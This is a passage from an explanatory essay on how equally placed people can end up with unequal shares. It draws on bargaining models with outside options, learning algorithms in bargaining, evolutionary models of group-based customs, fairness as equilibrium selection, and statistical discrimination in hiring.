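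A lottery, which Fish and Stark don't discuss, can change whether an equilibrium is blatantly unfair. If the firm draws names at random and there are jobs for a share s of the candidates, each candidate expects 0.5s − (1 − s), or 1.5s − 1, before the draw. With six jobs for ten people this is −0.1, so the equilibrium still isn't blatantly unfair. With seven jobs it is 0.05. The firm earns the same from every candidate, so it has no reason to object to a lottery. So if we judge by expected payoffs, a firm with seven jobs that always turns away the same three people is in a blatantly unfair equilibrium.

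With six jobs or fewer, no way of choosing among the candidates gives all of them a positive payoff, even on average. Fish and Stark see the monopoly as a possible argument for policies that change the setting, which more employers or more jobs would do. There can thus be a case for changing a game even when, as here, none of its equilibria is blatantly unfair.

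## Equally productive candidates who bargain to different wages

In Fish and Stark's market, a candidate accepts less than the market pays only because of a mistaken belief. Kamp and Fish show that wages can also be unequal when nobody is mistaken and nobody starts with an advantage. In their model, every pairing of a firm and a candidate creates the same surplus, set at 1, and firms don't dislike anyone, but some candidates can still end up with most of the surplus while others get almost none.

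### The market

Firms and candidates meet at random, and a coin toss decides who proposes first. The proposer suggests how to split the surplus, and the responder accepts or refuses. If the responder accepts, both leave the market. If the responder refuses, either side can walk away. If neither does, the responder makes the next proposal one round later. Each round of delay multiplies the value of a share by δ, a number between 0 and 1.

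If either side walks away, both go back to the pool and later meet someone new. Kamp and Fish describe τ as the cost of doing this, but in their proofs a person who leaves gets τ times the payoff they would expect from a new match. So τ is the fraction of that payoff they keep, and a higher τ means they lose less by leaving. With τ = 0.2, they lose four-fifths of it.

There are two types of candidate, here called A and B, who differ only in the strategies they play. A firm's match is an A candidate with probability p. Whenever people leave the market, others with the same strategies replace them, so the mix never changes.

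### Why the right to walk away matters

A subgame-perfect equilibrium, unlike a Nash equilibrium, can't depend on an empty threat. *Strategic Negotiations and Outside Options* (Cunyat, 1998) defines it as a set of strategies that form a Nash equilibrium after every possible history of the game, including those that never occur.

If nobody could walk away, the bargaining would have only one such equilibrium, which Ariel Rubinstein found in 1982. A responder who refuses becomes the proposer a round later, so the current proposer has to offer the responder δ times a proposer's share. If a proposer's share is x, then 1 − x = δx, so x = 1/(1 + δ). With δ = 0.9, the proposer gets about 0.53 and the responder 0.47. Since a coin toss decides who proposes first, everybody would average 0.5.

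As Cunyat explains, the result changes if proposers can walk away after a refusal, because any offer can then be an ultimatum. Whether a firm would carry out its threat to leave depends on what it expects from staying. If it stays, the candidate proposes next and can make an ultimatum too. A firm that expects this may as well leave, whereas one that expects ordinary bargaining should stay. Either expectation can be part of an equilibrium. *Rubinstein bargaining with two-sided outside options* (Ponsatí and Sákovics, 1998) shows that a continuum of subgame-perfect outcomes exists even if both sides get nothing when they leave. *Randomly Available Outside Options in Bargaining* extends this to negotiations where the chance to leave comes up only at random, provided the outside options are of middling value.

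### How a threat in round two supports a low wage in round one

With δ = 0.9, τ = 0.2 and equal numbers of A and B candidates, a B candidate gets 0.0625 on average and an A candidate about 0.84 in one of Kamp and Fish's equilibria. The B candidate's outside option is then 0.2 × 0.0625 = 0.0125. The firm averages about 0.55 over both types, so its outside option is about 0.11.

In this equilibrium, a B candidate who wins the coin toss asks for only 0.1125 and leaves the firm 0.8875. If the candidate asked for half, the firm would refuse and offer the candidate about 0.014 in round two. The firm would keep 0.986, which is worth 0.9 × 0.986, or about 0.8875, after the delay, so it gains by refusing anything less than that in round one. The candidate would accept 0.014 in round two because the firm would otherwise walk away, leaving the candidate with 0.0125.

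The firm's threat to walk away is credible because the firm loses nothing by carrying it out. It would get about 0.11 by leaving. If it stayed, the candidate would propose next and offer it 0.122, which is also worth about 0.11 after another round's delay.

If the firm wins the toss, it offers the B candidate 0.0125, and the candidate accepts. With an A candidate, the roles are reversed. When the firm proposes first, it has to offer 0.79, because the candidate would refuse anything less and take 0.878 in round two, which is worth 0.79 after the delay. An A candidate who proposes first takes 0.89 and leaves the firm its outside option of 0.11.

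Nobody carries out a threat in this equilibrium, because the responder always accepts the first offer. An observer would see A candidates asking for a lot and B candidates asking for little. But a B candidate who copied an A candidate's demands would do worse, because the firm would refuse and make its low offer in round two.

### The range of unequal wages

Write w(A) and w(B) for the firm's average share with each type, so that the candidates get 1 − w(A) and 1 − w(B). Kamp and Fish's Theorem 1 applies if τ is at most δ²/(1 + δ). Any pair of shares between 0 and 1 is then possible in a subgame-perfect equilibrium if it meets these conditions:

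- w(A) and w(B) are each at most (1 + δ − 2τ) / (2(1 − τ)).
- w(A) is at least (1 − δ + 2τ(1 − p)w(B)) / (2(1 − τp)).
- w(B) is at least (1 − δ + 2τp·w(A)) / (2(1 − τ(1 − p))).

The lower limit for one type depends on the other type's wage, because a firm that walks away from an A candidate may meet a B candidate next. With the numbers above, the upper limit is 1.5/1.6 = 0.9375. If the firm gets that much from B candidates, the lower limit for w(A) is (0.1 + 0.2 × 0.9375)/1.8, or about 0.16. The largest possible gap between the types is (δ − τ)/(1 − τp), here 0.7/0.9, or about 0.78.

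Now let people keep 0.4 of their expected payoff when they leave. The most unequal equilibrium changes as follows:

| | τ = 0.2 | τ = 0.4 |
|---|---|---|
| Firm's share with a B candidate | 0.94 | 0.92 |
| Firm's share with an A candidate | 0.16 | 0.29 |
| B candidate's share | 0.06 | 0.08 |
| A candidate's share | 0.84 | 0.71 |
| Gap between A and B | 0.78 | 0.625 |

Reducing the loss from leaving narrows the gap, but mostly because A candidates get less. B candidates gain only about 0.02, while the firm's average share rises from 0.55 to 0.60. A reformer who looked only at the gap would overestimate how much this helps B candidates.

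The formula reaches zero only when τ = δ. With δ = 0.9, this is well outside the theorem's range, which ends at a τ of about 0.43. Cunyat's survey finds a single equilibrium when outside options are large enough, which suggests what happens at higher values of τ. If τ is above δ, people lose less by starting again than by waiting a round, so someone would leave after any refusal and every offer would be an ultimatum. Proposers would offer only the responder's outside option, and since everyone is equally likely to propose first, both types would average 0.5. But people would have to keep more than nine-tenths of their expected payoff when they leave, which would be hard to achieve in any job market.

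The largest gap also depends on the share of candidates who are A. With τ still at 0.2, it is about 0.7 when A candidates are very rare and about 0.875 when nearly all candidates are A. A firm that mostly meets A candidates has a poor outside option, so each of them can demand more.

The theorem also covers equilibria in which the types swap places, and one in which firms take 0.9375 from everybody. None of these is blatantly unfair in Fish and Stark's sense, because even the worst-off candidates get something. An even split with everyone is also an equilibrium. All of these equilibria are efficient, since firms and candidates agree at once and waste nothing. Unlike a single meeting on the narrow pavement, this market therefore has an equilibrium that is both equal and efficient.

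### Two algorithms learn to bargain

To study how bargainers might arrive at an unequal equilibrium, Kamp and Fish have two learning algorithms play a simpler game against each other many times. One side proposes first, neither can switch partners, and both get 0 if they don't agree within one round (two in another version). Before each game, each algorithm chooses an offer for every round in which it proposes and a minimum acceptable offer, or threshold, for every round in which it responds.

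Both use a standard algorithm called Follow the Regularized Leader. After each game, it calculates the total each plan would have earned against all of the opponent's plans so far. It then subtracts a small penalty from every plan except a fixed reference plan, and picks the plan with the highest result. It breaks ties by choosing the largest offer or threshold.

Kamp and Fish prove that in the one-round game the responder ends up with the smallest of the proposer's opening offer, the responder's opening threshold and the threshold in the responder's reference plan. Suppose a firm opens with an offer of 0.5 to a candidate whose opening threshold is 0.3 and whose reference threshold is 0.6. They agree on 0.5 in the first game. The firm then learns that 0.3 would have been enough and offers that, but the candidate now holds out for 0.5, so they make no deal. In the third game the candidate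 goes back to a threshold of 0.3, which would have secured a deal both times. The firm offers 0.5 twice more, until 0.3 has the better record, and from the fifth game on both stay at 0.3. Because the candidate's opening threshold was low, they permanently get 0.2 less per game than the firm first offered.

In the two-round game, the responder can threaten to refuse the first offer and make a small counteroffer. Kamp and Fish prove that, for some opening plans, the algorithms settle on a Nash equilibrium. In their example, δ is 0.9 and a firm bargains separately with two candidates, opening with an offer of half to each. If offers and thresholds come in steps of 0.05, a candidate whose opening plan is to accept 0.05 in round one or, failing that, offer the firm everything in round two ends up with 0.05. The other candidate opens with a threshold of 0.95 and a counteroffer of about 0.056, and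 ends up with 0.95.

With the first candidate, the firm quickly learns to offer only 0.05. The tie-breaking rule raises the firm's round-two threshold to the whole surplus, so the candidate has nothing to gain by refusing. The second candidate settles for 0.5 for a while, then finds that refusing and making the tiny counteroffer would yield 0.85. The candidate returns to the 0.95 threshold, and in Kamp and Fish's account the firm gives in. The firm is indifferent at this point, since it gets 0.05 whether it gives in or waits for the counteroffer. The plans form a Nash equilibrium but not a subgame-perfect one, because the firm's final plan includes refusing that counteroffer in round two, which would only hurt the firm.

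Kamp and Fish also ran simulations of the two-round game with steps of one-sixteenth and up to 300 repetitions. They paired each of 64 opening plans for the proposer with each of 64 for the responder. Every run they report reached a Nash equilibrium, usually an unequal one. Proposers who opened with a high offer got fairly stable payoffs. Those who opened with a low offer averaged less than half of the surplus if their round-two threshold was low, but about half or more if it was high.

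Such algorithms have some appeal for a bargainer because they can be "no-regret", meaning the average payoff over many games falls short of the best single plan in hindsight by an amount that shrinks towards zero. Kamp and Fish prove this for their game, but with a different penalty from the one in their convergence results. No-regret learning doesn't generally lead to a Nash equilibrium. *The Economics of No-regret Learning Algorithms* (2026) explains that the overall record of play approaches a coarse correlated equilibrium, a broader category in which nobody could gain by committing in advance to a single action. The convergence in these bargaining games may therefore not carry over to other games.

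The learners also know far more than real negotiators. After every game they find out what each alternative plan would have earned, which the candidates in Fish and Stark's market never discover. Unequal outcomes persist anyway, so more information about the other side's plans wouldn't necessarily remove them.

### Would equal pay last?

Kamp and Fish write that fairness measures could detect the wage gap, but that "an intervention to equalize resources may not last". They reason that everyone in the model starts out equally entitled to the surplus and the gap arises anyway. This is a good argument against a one-off transfer. If a government compensated today's B candidates and changed nothing else, firms would still expect the next ones to settle for 0.0625.

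Equal wages can also be stable, because an even split is an equilibrium of the same market. Once everybody expects it, nobody gains by demanding more. If an intervention led everybody to expect an even split, its effect could last without further enforcement. Kamp and Fish don't model how a market moves from one equilibrium to another, so they can't say how large or how long such an intervention would have to be.

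However, firms could satisfy an equal-pay rule by treating everyone equally badly, as in Fish and Stark's market. With τ = 0.2, the theorem allows equilibria in which both types get the same share, anywhere from 0.0625 to 0.9375.

Changing the rules of bargaining looks more promising, although Kamp and Fish don't consider it. Suppose that after a refusal only the responder could walk away, and the proposer had to hear a counteroffer before leaving. Cunyat shows that Rubinstein's split is then the only equilibrium unless someone's outside option is worth more than the responder's share, which is 0.47 when δ = 0.9. With τ = 0.2, no outside option can be worth more than 0.2, so both types of candidate would average 0.5, whatever anyone had expected before.

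Some experimental evidence suggests that this rule about who can leave matters. Sloof (2005), in *Opting Out*, compared bargaining in which only the responder could leave with bargaining in which the proposer could leave too. In theory, first proposers should get much more when both can leave, and the results supported this after an adjustment to the theory. However, the experiment tested the advantage of proposing first, not a gap between groups.

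It is also unclear which equilibrium a real market would reach. *Bargaining Foundations for the Outside Option Principle* (Abreu and Manea, 2025) studies a seller who can bargain with either of two buyers. If the buyers value the good at 10 and 8 and everyone is very patient, the price is close to 8 as long as people ignore past disagreements. If their behaviour can depend on those disagreements, any price from 5 to 10 is possible. For example, a seller who nearly always returns to the buyer who has just refused gives the buyers little reason to compete. The unequal wages in Kamp and Fish's market also depend on past behaviour, because people carry out their threats only after someone departs from the expected offers.

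For the same reason, firms must be able to tell A and B candidates apart, and everyone must agree on how each type bargains. Kamp and Fish suggest that social norms could create such agreement, for example when women negotiate for higher salaries less often than men do. Their model takes the two types as given, so it can't explain why the types would correspond to gender or any other social group.

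## Customs that give one social group the larger share

People often use someone's gender, race, caste or age to predict how they will bargain. *Why Natural Social Contracts are Not Fair* (O'Connor, 2022) surveys models in which people learn from experience how to divide things. They usually end up sharing equally, but adding group labels often leads to unequal shares, even when the groups are identical in every other way.

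### The Nash demand game

Most of these models use the Nash demand game. Two people divide something worth 10, and each demands an amount without knowing the other's demand. If the demands add up to 10 or less, both get what they asked for. If they add up to more, the talks fail and both get only their outside option, which is 0 unless stated otherwise.

Every exact division, meaning any two demands that add up to 10, is a Nash equilibrium. Suppose one person asks for 8.7 and the other for 1.3. Whoever asks for more pushes the total above 10 and gets nothing, and whoever asks for less gets less. (Both demanding all 10 is also an equilibrium, since neither can gain by lowering their demand alone.) Unlike the unequal wages in Kamp and Fish's market, exact divisions need no threats to support them.

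To make learning easier to study, modellers usually allow only three demands, such as 4, 5 and 6:

| | Other asks for 4 | Other asks for 5 | Other asks for 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ask for 4 | 4, 4 | 4, 5 | 4, 6 |
| Ask for 5 | 5, 4 | 5, 5 | 0, 0 |
| Ask for 6 | 6, 4 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |

The equilibria are 4 and 6, 5 and 5, and 6 and 4, plus some in which people choose at random. The first three are all efficient, and 5 and 5 is also equal, so Dai's worry that there may be no fair equilibrium to move to applied on the narrow pavement but doesn't apply here. The remaining question is why people would settle on anything other than 5 and 5.

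### Why a single population tends to share equally

In 1996 the philosopher Brian Skyrms studied this game as a process of cultural evolution, in which people meet at random and copy whatever has worked well for others. If a third of the population makes each demand, asking for 4 always succeeds and yields 4. Asking for 5 succeeds in two meetings out of three and yields 3.33 on average, while asking for 6 succeeds in one out of three and yields 2. The demand for 6 therefore declines fastest. Once fewer than a fifth of people ask for 6, asking for 5 succeeds more than four-fifths of the time, so it yields more than 4 on average. The demand for 5 then spreads until everyone makes it.

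The population can also get stuck in a mix of unequal demands. If two-thirds ask for 4 and one-third for 6, both demands yield 4 on average, while asking for 5 yields only 3.33, so nobody has a reason to change. Modellers call this a fractious state. It wastes a fifth of the total, because some pairs ask for too little and others for too much. In a population without labels, equal division is the only custom under which every pair divides the whole 10, which is the main reason populations settle on it more often.

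Equal division wins even more often if people tend to meet others who behave as they do. In the extreme case, people meet only those who make the same demand, so those who ask for 5 get 5, those who ask for 4 get 4, and those who ask for 6 get nothing. O'Connor reports that repeated dealings between neighbours favour equal division for this reason.

The economist Peyton Young reached a similar conclusion by assuming that people sometimes make mistakes. In *The Emergence of Classes in a Multi-Agent Bargaining Model*, Axtell, Epstein and Young (2000) simulated a version of his model with demands of 30, 50 and 70 per cent. Each simulated person remembers what their most recent opponents demanded and usually makes the demand that would do best against them, but occasionally picks one at random. A long enough run of these random demands can push the population out of any custom. In the long run,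 the population spends most of its time sharing equally, because it takes more random demands to upset equal division than to end a fractious state.

Moving from the fractious state to equal division can take a very long time. With only ten people, each remembering 13 encounters and choosing at random a tenth of the time, it took more than 100,000 periods on average. The time grew exponentially with memory length and population size. A result about the very long run may therefore be of little use for predicting what any actual society will do.

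### What a visible label changes

Axtell and colleagues then gave each simulated person a tag, "dark" or "light". People remembered dark and light opponents separately and could treat them differently. In one run with 50 people of each kind, each group learned to share equally among its own members, but when the groups met, dark people asked for 70 per cent and light people for 30. This took only 225 periods, though the simulation contained no prejudice, force or difference in skill. In another run, dark people again shared equally with each other, while light people fought among themselves.

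The label makes this possible by distinguishing the two people who meet. If everyone is alike, they can't all follow a rule that gives one person 6 and the other 4, because they have no way to determine who should get the 6. Once they can see a label, they can all follow the rule "dark people ask for 6, light people for 4." A light person who asks a dark person for 5 then gets nothing instead of 4. O'Connor draws on the feminist philosophers Susan Moller Okin and Ann Cudd to argue that people in this position often cooperate with their own oppression because it is the best they can do individually.

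With demands of 4, 5 and 6, a person used to equal division starts asking for 4 when more than a fifth of their remembered opponents asked for 6. Under the unequal custom, someone used to getting 6 switches to 5 when more than a sixth of their remembered opponents asked for 5, because at one-sixth, asking for 6 yields an average of 6 × 5/6 = 5. So the unequal custom is slightly easier to upset. With demands of 3, 5 and 7, the difference is larger, with thresholds of two-fifths and two-sevenths. This fits the proof by Axtell and colleagues that, when mistakes are rare and memories long, equal division both within and between groups prevails in the very long run, even with labels. But when they tried to measure how long a class system would take to collapse, collapses were too rare to study, even with ten people in each group.

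### Why a small group may settle for less

An unequal custom affects members of a small group more than members of a large one. Suppose a minority makes up 20 per cent of a population in which people meet at random. Members of the same group get 5 each when they meet, but in mixed meetings the minority member gets 4 and the majority member gets 6. Minority members meet the majority four times out of five and average 4.2, while majority members meet the minority one time in five and average 5.2. Compared with equal sharing, each minority member loses four times as much as each majority member gains, and the majority may hardly notice the custom.

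Which custom arises can also depend on how often members of each group meet the other. Biologists had found that when two species benefit from each other, the one that evolves more slowly can end up with the larger share of the benefit, which they called the Red King effect. The philosopher Justin Bruner showed that something similar can happen between social groups. Minority members deal with the majority far more often than majority members deal with the minority, so they learn faster what to demand. If they first learn that modest demands are safe, they will start asking for 4 while the majority is still trying different demands, and the majority will then learn that it can ask for 6.

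*A Game-Theoretic Assessment of Anti-Discrimination Measures in Scientific Collaboration* (Berz, 2024) describes ten majority and five minority scientists with ten collaborations across group lines, so a majority scientist has one such partner on average and a minority scientist has two. Everyone first demands 4, 5 or 6 with equal probability, then picks the single demand that would have done best against all their partners in the other group. For a majority scientist with one partner, the three demands are equally likely to be best. For a minority scientist with two, 6 is best only if both partners asked for 4, which has a probability of 1/9, while 4 is best if either partner asked for 6, which has a probability of 5/9. The minority therefore tends to ask for less after this first adjustment, simply because its members have more partners in the other group.

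The effect depends on which demands are possible. If they are 4, 5 and 6, then against someone who makes each demand equally often, asking for 4 yields 4 and asking for 6 yields 2 on average, so a fast learner comes to ask for less. If the possible demands are 2, 5 and 8, asking for 2 yields 2 and asking for 8 yields 2.67, so there is less reason to make the low demand. In simulations in O'Connor's *The Cultural Red King Effect* (2017), the minority tended to lose out when the low demand was 3, 4 or 4.5, but gained a small advantage when it was 1 or 2. The minority also had a slight advantage when people could choose among nine demands, from 10 to 90 per cent.

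O'Connor argues that real conditions mostly favour the majority. When she made people in the nine-demand model averse to risk, the minority's advantage turned into a disadvantage, because a small but certain share became more attractive than a gamble on a larger one. Suspicion of strangers had a similar effect. In simulations with a 90 per cent majority and demands of 3, 5 and 7, the majority ended up taking 7 in about 20 per cent of runs when people had no bias, and in about 85 per cent when they always opened with a high demand to the other group. These additions are plausible, but they mean that the outcome is no longer explained by group size alone. Minorities have often ruled majorities, as white South Africans did under apartheid, which is much easier to explain by power than by speed of learning.

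### A test with real people

O'Connor's survey cites an experiment on the Red King effect published in *Synthese*. The experimenters ran 14 sessions, ten online and four in a laboratory, with eight people in each. They assigned six people to a large group and two to a small one, and everyone played only against the other group. Over 100 rounds, people in the small group played every time, while those in the large group played about 33 times each. Both sides could ask for 4 or 6 out of 10. The experimenters left out 5 because people in laboratories are strongly drawn to equal shares. They paid everyone $7 plus a bonus based on their results, and didn't tell anyone that there were groups.

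In the first 20 rounds, the two groups asked for 4 about equally often. In the last 20, the small group did so 69 per cent of the time and the large group 50 per cent. If the demands in each meeting were unrelated, members of the small group would earn about 3.7 points per meeting and members of the large group about 4.1. The small group asked for 4 more often than the large group in nine of the 14 sessions, and by more than 25 percentage points in seven of those nine. The large group asked for 4 more often by that margin in only one session.

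The experimenters call the result suggestive rather than conclusive. If group size made no difference, a gap this large in the predicted direction would turn up about 4 per cent of the time, and with so few sessions they had only a 58 per cent chance of detecting a real effect of this size. The gap might also have narrowed if the sessions had run longer, because people in the large group had played only a third as many games as those in the small group.

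The experiment tested one part of the explanation, that people who have more encounters can learn to ask for less. Nobody saw a label, so it couldn't show people treating a group differently. It also couldn't show an unequal custom winning against an equal one, because nobody could ask for 5. We can't use it to estimate how much of any real group's disadvantage comes from its size.

### A few powerful people can tilt a custom for their whole group

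A better outside option makes a person more willing to hold out for 5 instead of settling for 4. If a person's outside option is d and their opponent asks for 6 with probability h, asking for 4 always brings 4, while asking for 5 brings 5(1 − h) + dh on average. Asking for 4 is therefore better only if h is above 1/(5 − d). With d = 0, a person gives in once more than a fifth of their opponents ask for 6. With d = 3, they hold out until more than half do, and with d = 4, asking for 5 never brings less than asking for 4.

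LaCroix and O'Connor (2022), in *Power by Association*, asked what happens when only some members of a group have this advantage. In a simulated population of ten, they gave one member of one group a better outside option and left everyone else at 0. That person's whole group became more likely to end up with 6, and the better the outside option, the stronger the effect. People in the other group learned to demand less from the powerful person, then did the same with everyone who shared that person's label.

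If housework depended only on how well each partner would manage after a divorce, women who earn as much as their husbands should do about half of it. LaCroix and O'Connor cite evidence that they still tend to do more. A theory of individual bargaining can't explain this, but couples may be following a custom that formed when most women had worse outside options.

The effect disappeared when LaCroix and O'Connor paired people permanently from the start, because nobody could then apply what they had learned from one partner to another. It came back if people first met at random for a while. After 100 such rounds, with an outside option of 4.5 for the powerful, about 90 per cent of the powerful people ended up asking for 6. So did 31 per cent of the ordinary members of their group, twice the share expected if nobody had been powerful.

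Power can also lead to more power. O'Connor describes models in which a group that gets more now has a better outside option later. In these models, one of the two groups always ended up permanently ahead, even though they had started as equals.

### Does fairness select the custom?

The economist Ken Binmore gives ideas of fairness a more active role, as a device for choosing among equilibria. Life consists of repeated dealings, which have a vast number of possible equilibria, and Ślepowroński explains in *Fairness, Game Theory and Public Policy. The Case of Ken Binmore* that Binmore thinks fairness helps people settle on one quickly. They look for the agreement they would reach if they knew their identities would be reassigned at random after the negotiation. Binmore traces this version of Rawls's original position to early humans who shared food as insurance against a failed hunt. The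 device has no binding force and can only select among equilibria that the underlying game already has.

The economist Roger Myerson takes a similar view in *Justice, Institutions, and Multiple Equilibria* (2004). A shared idea of what is just can lead everyone to expect the same equilibrium, as can tradition or a recognised authority. In the demand game, if everyone thinks that half is fair and knows that others think so too, everyone will ask for 5 out of self-interest.

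Some evidence supports this. O'Connor notes that people who play the demand game in laboratories almost always ask for half, even when they might gain by asking for more. But these experiments usually involve strangers without group labels, and O'Connor's models also predict equal division under those conditions. The two accounts differ over what happens between groups. In the models, accidents or power can establish an unequal custom before anyone has an opinion about whether it is just. People may then come to think of 6 and 4 as what each group deserves, because that is the division they have always seen.

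Binmore's theory leaves plenty of room for this, as an example that Ślepowroński takes from Binmore shows. Adam and Eve can meet at any of ten places. If they fail to meet, Adam gets 4 and Eve gets 2. Four of the places are enough to show the problem:

| Place | Adam's payoff | Eve's payoff | Adam's gain over 4 | Eve's gain over 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 22 | 30 | 18 | 28 |
| 6 | 28 | 26 | 24 | 24 |
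| 7 | 34 | 22 | 30 | 20 |
| 8 | 40 | 18 | 36 | 16 |

An egalitarian would choose place 6, where both gain the same, and a utilitarian would choose place 8, where the total is highest. Two hard-headed bargainers of equal skill would choose place 7, where the product of their gains is highest. If Eve's outside option is 12 instead of 2, her gain at place 5 falls to 18, the same as Adam's, so the egalitarian choice moves from place 6 to place 5. Eve then gets 30 instead of 26, and Adam gets 22 instead of 28. The same standard of fairness now gives Eve more because she has become more powerful.

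Power also enters through the rate of exchange that people need to compare Adam's gains with Eve's. Binmore calls these rates social indices and leaves them to each culture. If a culture counts every unit that Eve gains as two, it will regard a deal as equal when she gains half as much as Adam. Binmore accepts this, writing that "Power is built into the rules of the game of life". Ślepowroński points out that Rawls designed the original position to keep such influences out, and that Binmore's version, which lets them in, can endorse very unequal results. Ślepowroński also thinks that Binmore applies the norms of small groups to whole societies when he recommends fairness for large-scale reform, though he often warns against doing so.

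Binmore and Myerson are probably right that shared ideas of justice help to select equilibria, but the selected equilibrium may not be just in any sense that should matter to the people who get 4. If the people who get 6 would object to the custom if the groups swapped shares, their approval shows only that it benefits them.

The models also raise a difficulty for the philosopher Robert Nozick, who held that a distribution is just if it came about through just steps. Everyone in the models makes offers freely, but one group can still end up with less for no defensible reason. O'Connor quotes the economist Kenneth Arrow, who raised the same worry in 1978 about a dominant group whose members each decide to trade with a minority only on bad terms. A follower of Nozick can accept that outcome as just, but must then accept that a just distribution can depend on race or gender.

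### Shifting expectations in the same game

O'Connor doubts that moral education or anti-bias training will do much against an entrenched custom, and expects more from protest and other collective action. The payoffs support this. Suppose training persuades a share y of the advantaged group to ask for 5 instead of 6. A disadvantaged person who asks for 5 then gets 5y on average, while asking for 4 guarantees 4, so asking for 5 is better only if y is above four-fifths. If instead a share x of the disadvantaged group insists on 5, an advantaged person who keeps asking for 6 gets 6(1 − x) on average, while asking for 5 guarantees 5, so asking for 5 is better once x is above one-sixth.

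More unequal customs take wider protest to overturn. Two-sevenths of the disadvantaged group must hold out when the custom is 7 and 3, and four-ninths when it is 9 and 1. But the protesters lose less with each refusal, 3 or 1 instead of 4.

The main obstacle, as in the hiring market, is that whoever refuses to follow the custom bears the losses, while others share the benefit. Under a custom of 6 and 4, someone who usually gets 4 and holds out for ten meetings loses 40. If the custom then changes to equal division, they gain 1 per meeting and need another 40 meetings to break even. O'Connor suggests creating places where members of marginalised groups can meet and coordinate, which addresses part of this problem, and a strike fund would address the rest. If the protest succeeds, equal division can last without further protest because it is also an equilibrium.

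### Changing the game

Removing or blurring the group label changes what players know about each other. O'Connor cites work by Popa and colleagues which found that unequal customs can't last if people are free to change their label, since those who get less will switch, and that such customs are less likely to arise if labels are hard to read. A small amount of confusion can be enough to end an unequal custom. Suppose that the two groups are equally large, that everyone shares equally within their own group, and that each person mistakes the other's group with probability e. An advantaged person who asks an apparent outsider for 6 succeeds only if both have read each other correctly, so the average payoff is 6(1 − e)². Asking for 5 fails only if the other person is also advantaged and makes the same mistake, so it pays 5(1 − e²). Asking for 6 is better only if e is below 1/11, so a custom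 of 6 and 4 is no longer an equilibrium if people misread labels more than about 9 per cent of the time. A custom of 7 and 3 remains an equilibrium until they misread labels a sixth of the time.

This also gives those who benefit a reason to keep labels clear. O'Connor mentions sumptuary laws, which barred members of oppressed groups from dressing like the privileged. She accepts that blurring race or gender is often impractical, and that reformers need the categories to measure and correct disadvantage. Blurring labels may also leave everyone worse off in games like the one on the pavement, where labels help people coordinate. The demand game doesn't show this drawback.

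Changing who meets whom has mixed effects. Long-term partners can work out their own terms, but LaCroix and O'Connor's simulations suggest that people who have already dealt with many others bring their old habits with them. Once an unequal custom exists, bringing the groups together more often doesn't help by itself. If a disadvantaged person gets 5 from a meeting within their own group and 4 from a mixed meeting, replacing one of the first with one of the second lowers their total by 1. Separating the groups would make their incomes equal in the model, but they would lose any gains from working together, which the model leaves out.

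O'Connor puts more weight on changing material circumstances, and writes that the models indicate that reparations would be more effective than implicit bias training. The demand game partly supports this. Raising the disadvantaged group's outside option from 0 to 3 makes its members hold out much longer while a custom is still forming, and they lose only 1 by each protest instead of 4. But once everybody on the other side asks for 6, a person with an outside option of 3 still does better by accepting 4. Only an outside option above 4 breaks the custom directly, and the result may then be 5 and 5 or a new custom that favours the other group, much as a heavy fine on the pavement only reversed who went first. If both groups have outside options above 4, neither will accept 4, so they can agree only on an equal division. A government that guaranteed these outside options would have to pay only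 when talks failed, which would be rare once people knew what to expect.

Another way to change the payoffs is to penalise unfair demands. Berz modelled a complaints board of the kind that German law requires, in a population with a 20 per cent minority. A colleague who didn't discriminate might report someone who did, and the person reported got nothing for that round. When people started with random demands, the majority came to exploit the minority in 21 per cent of runs without a board, and in fewer than 6 per cent when colleagues reported more than 40 per cent of the cases they saw. The board did much less when the unequal custom was already in place, and only about a tenth of those runs ended in equal division even if colleagues reported every case they noticed.

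Complaints boards worked poorly in Berz's simulations partly because nearly everyone in the majority was discriminating, so few people were left to report it. The simulated scientists also looked back only one round, so they probably became fair after a punishment and went back to asking for 6 when they next escaped one. Someone who considered average payoffs would stop asking for 6 as soon as the risk of punishment exceeded one-sixth, so complaints boards may work better than the model suggests. Training and organisational measures that helped employers to find discrimination themselves worked much better in the simulations, because they didn't depend on colleagues' awareness.

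O'Connor concludes that unfairness will keep coming back, because it requires only that people notice social categories, act on them and learn what benefits them. This is in some tension with the finding that equal division, once established, is harder to upset than unequal division. But people keep finding new things to divide, such as the credit for a scientific paper, and the customs they already follow influence how they divide them. In O'Connor's simulations of workplaces that a minority was entering for the first time, an unfair custom from outside was more likely to become the custom at work the more often people followed it at the start.

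## Self-fulfilling stereotypes in hiring and attempts to end them

In O'Connor's models, the two groups differ only in what their members have learned to demand. In a hiring market, a group's reputation can also affect what its members do before they meet an employer. If employers expect few people from a group to be skilled, they give the group fewer chances, so fewer of its members train, and the employers turn out to be right. Better information could help a candidate who underrated the market in Fish and Stark's model, but in this case everyone's beliefs are correct, so publishing the facts would only confirm them.

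*Theories of Statistical Discrimination and Affirmative Action* (Fang and Moro, 2010) traces the economics of statistical discrimination to two articles. In 1972, Edmund Phelps assumed that groups differ from the start, either in average productivity or in how reliably employers can judge their members. In 1973, Kenneth Arrow showed how differences could arise even between groups that start out identical. Only Arrow's explanation depends on multiple equilibria, including one in which the two groups end up equal.

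### How expectations come true

In Arrow's model, a firm can see which group a worker belongs to but has to pay for a test to find out whether the worker is skilled. Suppose a skilled worker produces 10 and each test costs 2. If firms believe that 80 per cent of a group are skilled, they expect to spend 2.5 on tests for every skilled worker they find, and competition pushes the skilled wage up to 7.5. If they believe that only 40 per cent of another group are skilled, they expect to spend 5 per skilled worker and pay a wage of 5. With an ordinary wage of 3, becoming skilled raises a person's wage by 4.5 in the first group and by 2 in the second. Suppose also that, in either group, 80 per cent of people would train for a gain of 4.5 but only 40 per cent would train for a gain of 2. Then the firms' beliefs about both groups come true.

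*Will Affirmative-Action Policies Eliminate Negative Stereotypes?* (Coate and Loury, 1993) developed this into a fuller model. Equal-pay laws force employers to pay both groups the same for the same job, so employers discriminate in whom they assign to the skilled job. Workers first decide whether to train. The cost of training varies among workers, but its distribution is the same in both groups. An employer then sees a worker's group and an imperfect test result. Every worker wants the skilled job, but the employer profits only from giving it to someone who has trained.

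Coate and Loury's main example, which Fang and Moro also present, uses a test with three possible results. Both give it in algebra, and the numbers here are an illustration. Suppose the skilled job is worth 1 more to a worker than the ordinary job, and training costs are spread evenly between 0 and 1. Of the trained workers, 40 per cent pass and 60 per cent get an unclear result. Of the untrained, 80 per cent fail and 20 per cent get an unclear result. The employer gains 1 by giving the skilled job to a trained worker and loses 3 by giving it to an untrained one.

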